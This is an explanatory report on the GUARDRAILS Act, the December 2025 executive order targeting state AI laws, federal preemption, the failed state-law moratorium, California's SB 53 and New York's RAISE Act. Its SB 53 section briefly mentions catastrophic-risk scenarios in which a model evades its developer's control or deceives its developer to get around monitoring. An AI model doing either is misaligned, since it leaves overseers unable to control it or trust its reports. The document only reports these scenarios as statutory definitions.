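# The GUARDRAILS Act and President Trump's Order Against State AI Laws

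## State AI laws, federal preemption and the failed moratorium

The GUARDRAILS Act (Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards Act) is a bill that Democrats in the US Congress introduced in March 2026 to cancel President Donald Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 against state laws on artificial intelligence. Its single operative sentence, identical in the U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARDRAILS Act* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *GUARDRAILS Act* (2026), would strip the order of legal force and forbid federal spending to carry it out.

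An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Trump signed this one after Congress had twice declined that year to stop states from regulating AI.

### What the states had passed

MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislatures for clients, counted 1,208 AI bills across all 50 states in 2025, up from 634 in 2024. Of these, 144 became law, compared with 99 the year before, according to its year-end report, *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. PYMNTS reported that Chelsea Canada of the National Conference of State Legislatures named the lack of movement in Congress as a key driver of the states' activity.

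Advocates of a single national rule often cite the thousand-odd bills, as MultiState (2025) noted in December. That figure is a poor measure of how much regulation AI companies face, because the firm's tracker includes nearly anything that touches on AI, including study committees, school budgets, self-driving cars and even "right to compute" bills, which aim to limit regulation. Of the 144 laws, 67 dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and 28 put duties on private companies, mostly companies in one industry or with one use of AI. An earlier breakdown, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), covered the 136 laws passed by November and found 26 with private-sector duties, only five of them broad. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI, and found 210 in 42 states, of which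 20 passed. So companies' lawyers had to read somewhere between 20 and 30 of the year's new state laws closely. Those laws could still be a real burden, since some came from California, where much of the industry is based.

California also passed the law that drew the most attention, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to developers, the companies that build AI systems, but not to deployers, which use those systems, for example to screen job applicants. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). A year earlier, he had vetoed a safety bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who also wrote SB 53.

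The statute, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, address the risks they find and protect unreleased models from theft. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. Roughly every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

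SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The law does not forbid the release of any model, but developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. One reportable incident is a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that clearly raises the catastrophic risk.

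When Trump issued his order on December 11, 2025, New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it. She signed it days later on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, according to the National Law Review. The original text barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to hire an outside auditor every year, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley. The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, removed both provisions, and much of what replaced them copies California law.

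Most of the remaining differences make New York's law stricter than California's. Developers in New York have 72 hours to report an incident. They can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's maximum is $1 million for each violation. New York's original bill set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, renew their registration at least every two years, and help fund the office, which can write further rules. However, New York dropped its special protection for whistleblowers, while California has one.

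The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and New York is preparing to enforce it. Hochul announced the oversight office's first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler's (2026) *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. By mid-November, registration was open and Attorney General Letitia James had set up an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' (2026) *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

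Other state laws govern decisions about individuals that software makes or helps to make. The broadest is Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which the legislature had postponed to June 2026 before Trump's order singled it out. In 2025, legislators in other states introduced about a dozen bills that would have put similarly broad duties on deployers, but according to MultiState, none of the algorithmic discrimination bills became law. Virginia's came closest, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. The laws that did pass were narrower and mostly concerned health care. Nebraska prohibits using an algorithm as the sole basis for denying treatment as medically unnecessary. Texas bars the agents who review treatment claims from leaving an adverse decision to an automated system. Outside health care, Nevada prohibits public utilities from letting AI make the final decision to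 cut service in an emergency.

Deepfake laws mostly punish the person who makes or spreads the fake, but a few also apply to the companies that host it. Texas, for example, gives websites and apps 72 hours to remove a sexual deepfake after a reasonable request. California's SB 243 requires operators of AI companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind minors every three hours to take a break. Illinois forbids AI to conduct therapy, and Utah bars companies from selling what users type into mental health chatbots. Several of these states have Republican governors and legislatures, which largely explains why the moratorium failed in Congress.

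### How federal law displaces state law

Washington's power to override such laws comes from the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. Lawyers call the displacement of state law by valid federal law preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer by Congress's own research staff, distinguishes several forms:

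- Express preemption: Congress writes the displacement into the statute. The Airline Deregulation Act, for example, bars state laws related to airlines' prices, routes and services.
- Field preemption: federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves states no room. Nuclear safety is the usual example.
- Conflict preemption: a company cannot obey both laws at once, or the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court rejected a state-law claim over a car without an airbag, because federal safety rules had deliberately left carmakers a choice of restraints.

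In preemption cases, judges ask what Congress intended. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless Congress clearly meant it to, but it has applied that presumption inconsistently and in some cases has not mentioned it. Either way, preemption requires some federal law, and when Trump signed his order Congress had enacted no general AI statute.

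A federal regulation can preempt state law just as a statute can, provided that Congress gave the agency the authority to issue it. In *Geier*, the regulation was a Transportation Department safety standard. An agency issuing such a regulation uses lawmaking power delegated by Congress, whereas a president signing an executive order is ordinarily telling subordinates how to use the powers they already have. For that reason, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), an analysis for the legal research group LawAI, concludes that the December 2025 order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws", and adds that the order does not claim to. *AI Executive Order Presentation* (Sehgal, 2026), a briefing for Vermont legislators, makes the same distinction between orders and regulations.

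Politicians in both parties agreed that an executive order cannot preempt state law. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, wrote in a post quoted by LAist that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who later co-sponsored the GUARDRAILS Act, made the same point in a statement carried by Government Technology and also called the order unconstitutional. An order is not unconstitutional merely because it cannot preempt state law. It can still lawfully call for lawsuits or grant reviews, though whether each instruction is lawful is a separate question.

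DeSantis added that Congress could, in theory, preempt the states through legislation, which Republican leaders in Congress had been trying to do since May.

### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

The attempt began in the House, inside the tax and spending bill that Trump called his "big, beautiful bill". Sullivan (2025) pointed out in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* that the provision sat in a section about modernizing the federal government's own computer systems. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, with some exceptions (Center for American Progress Action reprints the wording). It would not have replaced the suspended state rules with federal ones. The House passed the bill on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214.

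Supporters argued that AI is interstate commerce by nature. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that "AI doesn't understand state borders" and said the country could not have "a patchwork of 50 states". The White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed the pause, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described it as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta.

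Even Moreno doubted that the House text would survive Senate procedure. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps out of such bills any provision that is mainly about something other than the budget. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal funding. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, Cruz renamed it a "temporary pause" and made compliance a condition for additional funds from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), the federal fund of about $42 billion for extending internet service. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on such questions, eventually found that the proposal complied with the Byrd Rule.

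The amount of money a state could lose by defying the moratorium was disputed. The provision added $500 million to BEAD, but the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that fought the moratorium, argued that Cruz's revised text likely put the whole program at risk. According to an opponents' analysis from the Senate Commerce Committee, every state would have to certify that it was observing the pause, even if it wanted none of the new $500 million. Until it did so, it could not commit money to the companies that were to build its network. Utah, the analysis's example, had already been allocated $317 million of BEAD money. Both sources opposed the provision, but Axios (2025) reported that Republican senators also objected to the risk to popular internet grants, and that some thought their own states' AI laws worth keeping.

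Outside the Senate, 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed the moratorium. MeriTalk reports that more than 260 of the legislators signed a letter against it. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress, which seldom agree, also opposed it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement for Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat.

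The last chance of a deal depended on Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican worried about the effect on child safety and privacy laws. She and Cruz agreed to cut the pause to five years and exempt some state laws, but she then withdrew, saying the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". According to Nextgov/FCW's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), the moratorium could have halted enforcement of Tennessee's own laws on deepfakes and on AI in education. Blackburn joined Cantwell, the Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey and the Maine Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate passed it 99 to 1 early on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. Trump signed the bill without the moratorium three days later.

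The tally overstates opposition to preemption, because Cruz himself voted to strike his own provision. Blackburn told colleagues that Congress could not block the states until it had passed preemptive federal laws, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework. The provision the Senate rejected would have banned state rules without putting federal ones in their place. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working toward preemption.

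Supporters of preemption next turned to the defense policy bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. Trump publicly backed a ban on state AI laws in November 2025, and he, his staff and the technology industry pressed hard for preemption language, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). The effort failed in early December. A Tech Policy Press analysis that argued against preemption reported that neither the bill's bipartisan drafters nor the wider Senate supported the idea, and that prominent Republican governors opposed it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called it "a terrible provision" that should stay out of the bill.

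The White House had meanwhile floated a draft executive order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". Tech Policy Press saw the draft as an apparent admission that the legislation was doomed. On the day of the signing, Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, asked for an order that left state laws alone. Trump signed a text very close to the draft, with a milder title, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence".

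## What the December 2025 order tells federal agencies to do

At the signing, David Sacks, the president's special advisor for AI and crypto, said the administration would work with Congress on a federal framework and that, "in the meantime", the order would give Trump "tools to push back on the most onerous and excessive state regulations". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported his remarks.

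Each of those tools is an instruction to federal officials. Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has nine sections and fewer than 1,400 words. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025) that the order is not self-executing, so nothing happens until an agency acts. The firm expected state laws to stay in effect in the meantime.

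### The complaints and the policy

In section 1, Trump makes three complaints about state laws. The first is that state-by-state regulation "by definition creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The second is that states increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias within models". His example is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which he says could push developers into making their models give false answers so that no protected group faces "differential treatment or impact". The third is that state laws sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders, impinging on interstate commerce".

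Colorado's law is the only one the order names. Bullock thinks it is a bad law but found nothing in it that appears to require an untruthful output. The patchwork complaint is easier to support, although MultiState counted 28 laws with duties for private companies in 2025, far short of 50 regimes. In response to the complaint about interstate commerce, John Bergmayer of the nonprofit Public Knowledge told NPR that states are allowed to regulate it and "do it all the time" (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations*, 2026). The complaint therefore depends on whether state laws regulate it "impermissibly", and the order gives no example of one that does.

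Trump calls on Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would also protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities. Until that standard exists, he wants his administration to curb the state laws he considers worst.

Section 2 makes it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". Officials must judge state laws against this policy when deciding which to list or challenge, but the order does not define "minimally burdensome" or "onerous". It also does not define "State AI law", so the instructions could cover anything from SB 53 to a statute on self-driving cars.

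### The instructions

The fixed dates in this table are counted from the order's signing on December 11, 2025. The last column gives the statute, if any, that the order cites for each task.

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline | Statute cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | None |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation that identifies onerous state AI laws and laws to refer to the task force | March 11, 2026 | 47 U.S.C. 902(b), on the department's communications functions |
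| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce, through the assistant secretary who heads the NTIA | Issue a notice that makes states with onerous AI laws ineligible for BEAD non-deployment funds | March 11, 2026 | 47 U.S.C. 1702(e)–(f), on running BEAD and spending its money |
| 5(b) | All executive departments and agencies | Determine whether they may tie discretionary grants to a state's AI laws | None | None |
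| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes its list | None |
| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on AI models and on when federal law preempts state laws that alter truthful outputs | March 11, 2026 | 15 U.S.C. 45, the ban on unfair and deceptive practices |
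| 8 | Special Advisor for AI and Crypto; Assistant to the President for Science and Technology | Prepare a legislative recommendation that preempts conflicting state laws | None | None |

The task force's sole job is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the section 2 policy. But a court will not strike down a state law for being inconsistent with a president's policy, so the government's lawyers also need a legal claim. The order suggests arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or, more broadly, that it is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment".

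The Commerce Department's evaluation must identify at least the laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and those that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Trump's complaint about Colorado concerns altered outputs. The disclosure clause could reach SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require developers to publish and report information. The department may also name state laws that promote innovation. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology told IAPP that he expected political considerations to drive these choices, not technical or legal analysis. Hall worked for more than six years at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD.

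Once the department has its list, the NTIA must issue a notice telling the states on it that they cannot have non-deployment funds, the BEAD money left over after a state has paid for its approved network construction. The notice must also describe how fragmented state regulation of AI "threatens to undermine BEAD-funded deployments", so the agency has to argue for a link between AI laws and broadband whether or not it finds one. Similarly, the FTC's policy statement "must explain the circumstances under which" federal law preempts certain state laws, which presumes that such circumstances exist. A policy statement is an agency's published reading of a law it enforces and is not binding as a regulation is.

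The FCC chairman has more discretion, because he only has to open a proceeding "to determine whether" to adopt a standard. Elliot Tarloff, a former senior privacy official at the commission, told IAPP that this would likely mean a notice of inquiry, in which the agency collects comments before it proposes any rule.

Section 5(b) applies to every agency, so it is much broader than the BEAD notice. Each agency must review its discretionary grants and determine whether it may make them conditional on a state not enacting a conflicting AI law. A state that already has such a law would have to make a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant. The order itself does not impose these conditions.

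### How the parts depend on each other

The Commerce Department's list of state AI laws matters most for BEAD and the FCC. A state can lose its BEAD non-deployment funds only if one of its laws is on the list, yet the list and the notice that relies on it were due on the same day. The FCC chairman's 90-day deadline starts only when the department publishes the list. If the department had published it on March 11, 2026, the chairman would have had until June 9.

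The task force can go ahead without the list, because section 3 covers all inconsistent state laws, "including, if appropriate," those that the department identifies. Agencies reviewing their grants don't need to wait for the list either. Section 5(b) applies to any AI law that conflicts with the order's policy, and it expressly includes laws that the task force has challenged, whether or not the challenge succeeds. If an agency concluded that it could lawfully attach such a condition, the Justice Department could put a state's grants at risk by filing a suit, before a judge had ruled on the state's law.

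The FTC statement and the legislative recommendation do not depend on any of this. Sacks connects most of the tasks, because the order tells officials to consult him on all of them except the BEAD notice and makes him a co-author of the recommendation.

### What section 8(b) exempts

Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology assistant, were to draft a federal framework that preempts state laws in conflict with the order's policy. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* describes the result, the framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026. Section 8(b) says that the recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on certain subjects:

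- Child safety protections, which the order does not define.
- AI computing and data center infrastructure, "other than generally applicable permitting reforms". The White House could thus still ask Congress to override state permitting rules through a reform that applies to construction generally.
- A state government's own procurement and use of AI. A rule about the software that a state welfare office may buy falls under this heading, while a rule for private employers does not.
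- "Other topics as shall be determined". The order does not say who determines them.

These exemptions apply only to the proposal to Congress. Section 8(b) refers only to that recommendation, and the exemptions do not appear in section 3 on lawsuits, section 4 on the Commerce list or section 5 on funding. For example, California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to remind minors to take a break. The White House could not propose that Congress preempt the law's child safety protections, but the order does not stop the Commerce Department from calling the law onerous or the task force from challenging it.

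Bullock drew attention to this gap within days of the signing, when much of the online discussion treated the child safety exemption as a major concession. Some conservative commentators replied that agencies would leave child safety laws alone anyway. The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. That assurance is broader than section 8(b), which mentions neither fraud nor consumers, but officials can drop it without amending the order. It may also be hard to keep because, as Bullock observed, "child safety" is a loose category and states could recast many of the laws the White House most dislikes as child safety laws.

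The words "otherwise lawful" narrow the exemption further. For example, if the administration believes that a child safety law violates the First Amendment, it can argue that section 8(b) does not cover the law.

### "Consistent with applicable law"

Section 9 contains general provisions like those in most presidential orders. The most important requires agencies to carry out the order in a way "consistent with applicable law" and only as far as appropriations allow. Agencies must therefore stay within their legal powers. For example, if the BEAD statute does not let the NTIA withhold money over a state's AI laws, section 5(a) does not require it to. Section 5(a) also has its own limit, making states ineligible only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

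The phrase does not make an agency's action lawful, however. Bullock cites an earlier executive order that told agencies to take "any lawful actions" to keep federal money from so-called sanctuary jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The Department of Transportation responded by adding immigration conditions to its grants, affected states sued, and in November 2025 a federal district court in Rhode Island ruled the conditions unlawful. The phrase does make the order itself harder to challenge, because a state will usually have to wait for an agency to act and then show that the agency lacked the power.

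Under Section 9, agencies can carry out the order only with money that Congress provides, and agencies and their heads keep the powers that statutes give them. The section also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A company that wanted the Commerce Department to list Colorado's law, for example, could not sue under the order if the department missed its deadline.

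### From the leaked draft to the signed order

On November 18, 2025, Trump complained on social media about "overregulation by the States", and the next day his administration circulated a six-page draft order, as Hendrix reported in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (2025). The copy that Macias described in *Trump administration eyes sweeping federal power over AI, draft order shows* (2025) was marked "Deliberative / Predecisional / Draft". Politico's sources thought Trump might sign it on Friday, November 21, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump could sign executive order to preempt state AI laws* (2025).

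Trump waited almost three weeks longer. The law firm DLA Piper described the draft as "apparently paused" while Congress again failed to pass a moratorium (*New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation*, 2025).

In *Rumored Trump EO*, a transcription that a user of the forum LessWrong made with ChatGPT, the draft has the same nine sections, tasks and deadlines as the signed order. The tone of section 1 changed most. In the draft, Trump attacked SB 53 as a burdensome law resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. He blamed such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning people who stoke fear to win rules that favor them. Hashim's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption* (2025), which broke the story for the newsletter Transformer, included both passages. In the signed order, the complaint about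 interstate commerce and the promise to protect children replaced them.

Bullock concluded from the cuts that federal action against SB 53 had gone from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". Trump's remarks at the signing suggested less of a retreat. According to IAPP, he spoke of "hostile actors" with onerous AI laws and cited California, Illinois and New York.

The instructions changed less between the draft and the final order. Under the draft, the task force would have challenged state AI laws in general, and a state would have lost its BEAD money for any law that the Commerce Department identified as conflicting with federal policy. The final order limits the lawsuits to laws inconsistent with the section 2 policy and the BEAD penalty to "onerous" laws. Since the administration decides which laws meet those descriptions, these limits restrain it very little. The draft also told agencies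 to take "immediate steps" to review their grants. The final order drops the urgency but has agencies consult Sacks. Bullock thought this might make them marginally more willing to withhold money, if one busy adviser could keep up with so many programs.

Section 8(b) was not in the draft. Bullock was surprised that the draft did not mention child safety, because Republican preemption proposals typically make some concession on it. The final order also has Kratsios, instead of the White House's director of legislative affairs, write the recommendation with Sacks.

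### Later orders on AI

Trump's later AI orders have left the December 2025 order in place. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 deals with cybersecurity and voluntary national security oversight of advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The White House's fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the December order among the president's achievements, so the administration plainly did not regard the June order as a replacement.

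Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026 replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the executive branch's official language. It applies to future documents and states that it does not immediately alter earlier presidential actions, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), so the December 2025 order remains in force and still refers to "State AI laws". Updating the term in that order would not change which laws it covers, because the September order's definition of Super Intelligence includes the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law. Agencies have been slow to adopt the new term, and some were still writing "AI" in early December 2026, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

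## The GUARDRAILS Act: its text, its sponsors and what it would do

The December 2025 order has no expiry date. Richards (2021) explained in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service guide, that an executive order stays in effect even after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down, a president changes or revokes it, or Congress overrides it. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, had a draft bill to override the order by the afternoon after Trump signed it. The draft on his House website is time-stamped December 12, 2025, 4:42 p.m.

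The draft already had the title GUARDRAILS Act and the operative sentence of the bill Beyer introduced three months later. Under that sentence, the order "shall have no force or effect", and agencies may not spend federal money to "implement, administer, enforce, or carry out" it. The bill's only other section gives the act's name.

### Sponsors and progress

In a statement on the order, published by the local news site ALXnow, Beyer said he was "actively exploring legislative options with members in both chambers and both parties", but none of the bill's 33 original cosponsors was a Republican. Four of them led the bill with him: Doris Matsui, Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs of California, and April McClain Delaney of Maryland.

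The official text from the U.S. House of Representatives dates the introduction of H.R. 8031 to Friday, March 20, 2026. MeriTalk reported that it was introduced on a Wednesday, which is probably a mistake, because Beyer's announcement of the bill criticized the legislative framework that the White House published on March 20. *Rep. McClain Delaney Joins Colleagues in Introducing Legislation* (2026), a March 24 release from April McClain Delaney's office, says "last week", which fits the official date. The lists of cosponsors also differ by one name, with John Larson of Connecticut in Beyer's announcement and Rick Larsen of Washington in the government's own record, GovInfo's *H.R. 8031 (IH)* (2026).

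Brian Schatz of Hawaii introduced the same text in the Senate on March 26 as S. 4216. His cosponsors were Chris Coons and Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware, Chris Murphy of Connecticut, Andy Kim of New Jersey and Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, all Democrats.

The House sent its bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Judiciary Committee, and the Senate sent its version to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Neither bill has visibly moved since. Legisletter's bill-tracking page *S. 4216*, updated in late June, showed no action on the Senate bill after its referral. By then, the House bill had 35 cosponsors and the Senate bill still had five. Around the start of September, Modern Action, a site that helps people write to Congress, listed the House bill as in committee with no vote scheduled.

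Much of this is due to the committees. A chair largely decides which bills get a hearing, and the chairs of both lead committees, Brett Guthrie in the House and Ted Cruz in the Senate, want to preempt state AI laws. The bill also had few cosponsors on the committees. In early June, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 8031*, six of the 54 members of Energy and Commerce had cosponsored it, as had two of the 42 on Judiciary. On the Senate committee, three of Schatz's 27 colleagues had cosponsored his bill. Among all House Democrats, fewer than one in five had signed on.

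Neither Beyer's nor Schatz's announcement names an outside organization that endorses the bill. Opponents have said little about it, perhaps because they have no reason to while it is stuck in committee. For the opposing view, Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* quoted a White House news release saying that the March framework "can succeed only if it is applied uniformly across the United States". That is an objection to state AI laws in general, not a reply to Schatz.

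### The sponsors' reasons

The sponsors' argument is mostly about timing. They think Congress should write national AI rules and states should be free to protect their residents until it does. In the House announcement from his office, *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*, Don Beyer said that states must keep their ability to act "until federal action ensures safe and responsible AI development, deployment, and use". Lieu called any attempt by Trump to make law through an executive order "a sham" and said he would welcome an effort by the administration to work with Congress on a federal framework. A member could therefore consistently vote for the GUARDRAILS Act and later vote to preempt state laws.

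Matsui, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee for communications and technology, called the order "illegal coercion" because it holds back broadband funds that Congress had already provided. Chris Murphy gave the broadest list of reasons, saying in a statement from his office that states have to protect families from a technology that could destroy millions of jobs, addict children to chatbots, raise utility bills and deepen loneliness.

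Both announcements call the order a "moratorium" in their headlines. This is wrong, since the order does not require any state to stop enforcing an AI law. Schatz seems to have noticed the problem, because his later statement describes the order accurately. In the House announcement, he called "preventing states from enacting common-sense regulation" dangerous. In his office's later announcement, *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation To Repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*, he replaced "preventing" with "discouraging" and added that states "must not be penalized" for acting in the public interest.

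### Markey's bill, and one with a similar name

Senate Democrats already had a bill against the order when Schatz introduced his. On December 17, 2025, Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced the States' Right to Regulate AI Act, S. 3557, with ten cosponsors, as Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* (2025) reported. They included Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and the independent Bernie Sanders of Vermont. None of these eleven senators is among the six behind the GUARDRAILS Act, so the two bills have 17 backers in total. The bills' pages show no sign of a disagreement between the two groups, which may differ only because of which senators each sponsor asked.

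Markey's bill, the U.S. Senate's *States' Right to Regulate AI Act*, would leave the order in place but bar the use of federal funds "to implement, administer, or enforce" it. The bill has nothing like the "no force or effect" clause. "I am confident that the courts will strike down Trump's illegal power grab," Markey said in his office's *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation to Block Trump’s Executive Order* (2025). His bill also went to the Commerce Committee, where it was still sitting in June.

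The similarly named *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4113, concerns only the Department of Defense, not state laws. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced it on March 17, 2026, three days before Beyer's bill. According to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), it would bar the department from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, and from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorization.

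### Why Congress can cancel an executive order

The Constitution does not mention executive orders. An order has legal force only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated to him by statute. Congress can take back a power it has delegated, so it can also modify or nullify an order that depends on that power. Richards writes that Congress cannot do this when the order depends on a power that the Constitution gives to the president alone.

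Courts usually start from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War. In a concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done on the subject. It is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. If Congress has been silent, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where both branches may have some authority. If Congress has opposed the action, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb", and he can prevail only if he alone has power over the matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* concludes that an order that directly contradicts a statute has no legal effect unless the president can justify it by an exclusive constitutional power.

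A president prevailed on those terms in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). Congress had passed a law that let US citizens born in Jerusalem have "Israel" listed as their place of birth in their passports. The State Department refused because the United States did not then recognize any country's sovereignty over the city. The Supreme Court held that only the president can recognize foreign sovereigns and that the law was unconstitutional because it made him contradict himself in an official document. Richards infers that Congress also could not revoke an executive order based on such a power.

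The December 2025 order mostly does not rest on the president's own constitutional powers. Trump invokes "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" in general terms, as presidents do, but the specific provisions he cites are all statutes, which Congress wrote and can change. Grants to states are federal spending, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control.

Two sections of the order come closer to the president's own powers, though no court has considered the question and what follows is inference. Section 8 tells two White House advisers to draft a bill. The Constitution says that the president shall recommend measures to Congress, and it is hard to see how Congress could forbid him to have one drafted. Blocking Section 8 would have little practical effect, because the White House sent Congress its framework in March. Section 3, on the AI Litigation Task Force, matters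 more. In *Trump v. United States*, its 2024 decision on presidential immunity, the Supreme Court treated control over federal criminal investigations and prosecutions as the president's alone. The administration might argue that this also covers his instructions to the Attorney General about civil suits against states. That would extend the ruling considerably, and Congress regularly decides by statute when the government may sue and over what.

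The bill's spending clause would give Congress some protection if a court accepted such an argument. Even in *Zivotofsky*, the Court said that a president who recognizes a country still cannot build an embassy there unless Congress pays for it.

### Earlier repeals

Congress has cancelled executive orders before, in much the same words. In 1993 it declared that President George H. W. Bush's order directing the health secretary to set up a fetal tissue bank for research "shall not have any legal effect". The Energy Policy Act of 2005 revoked an order of December 13, 1912 that had created a naval petroleum reserve.

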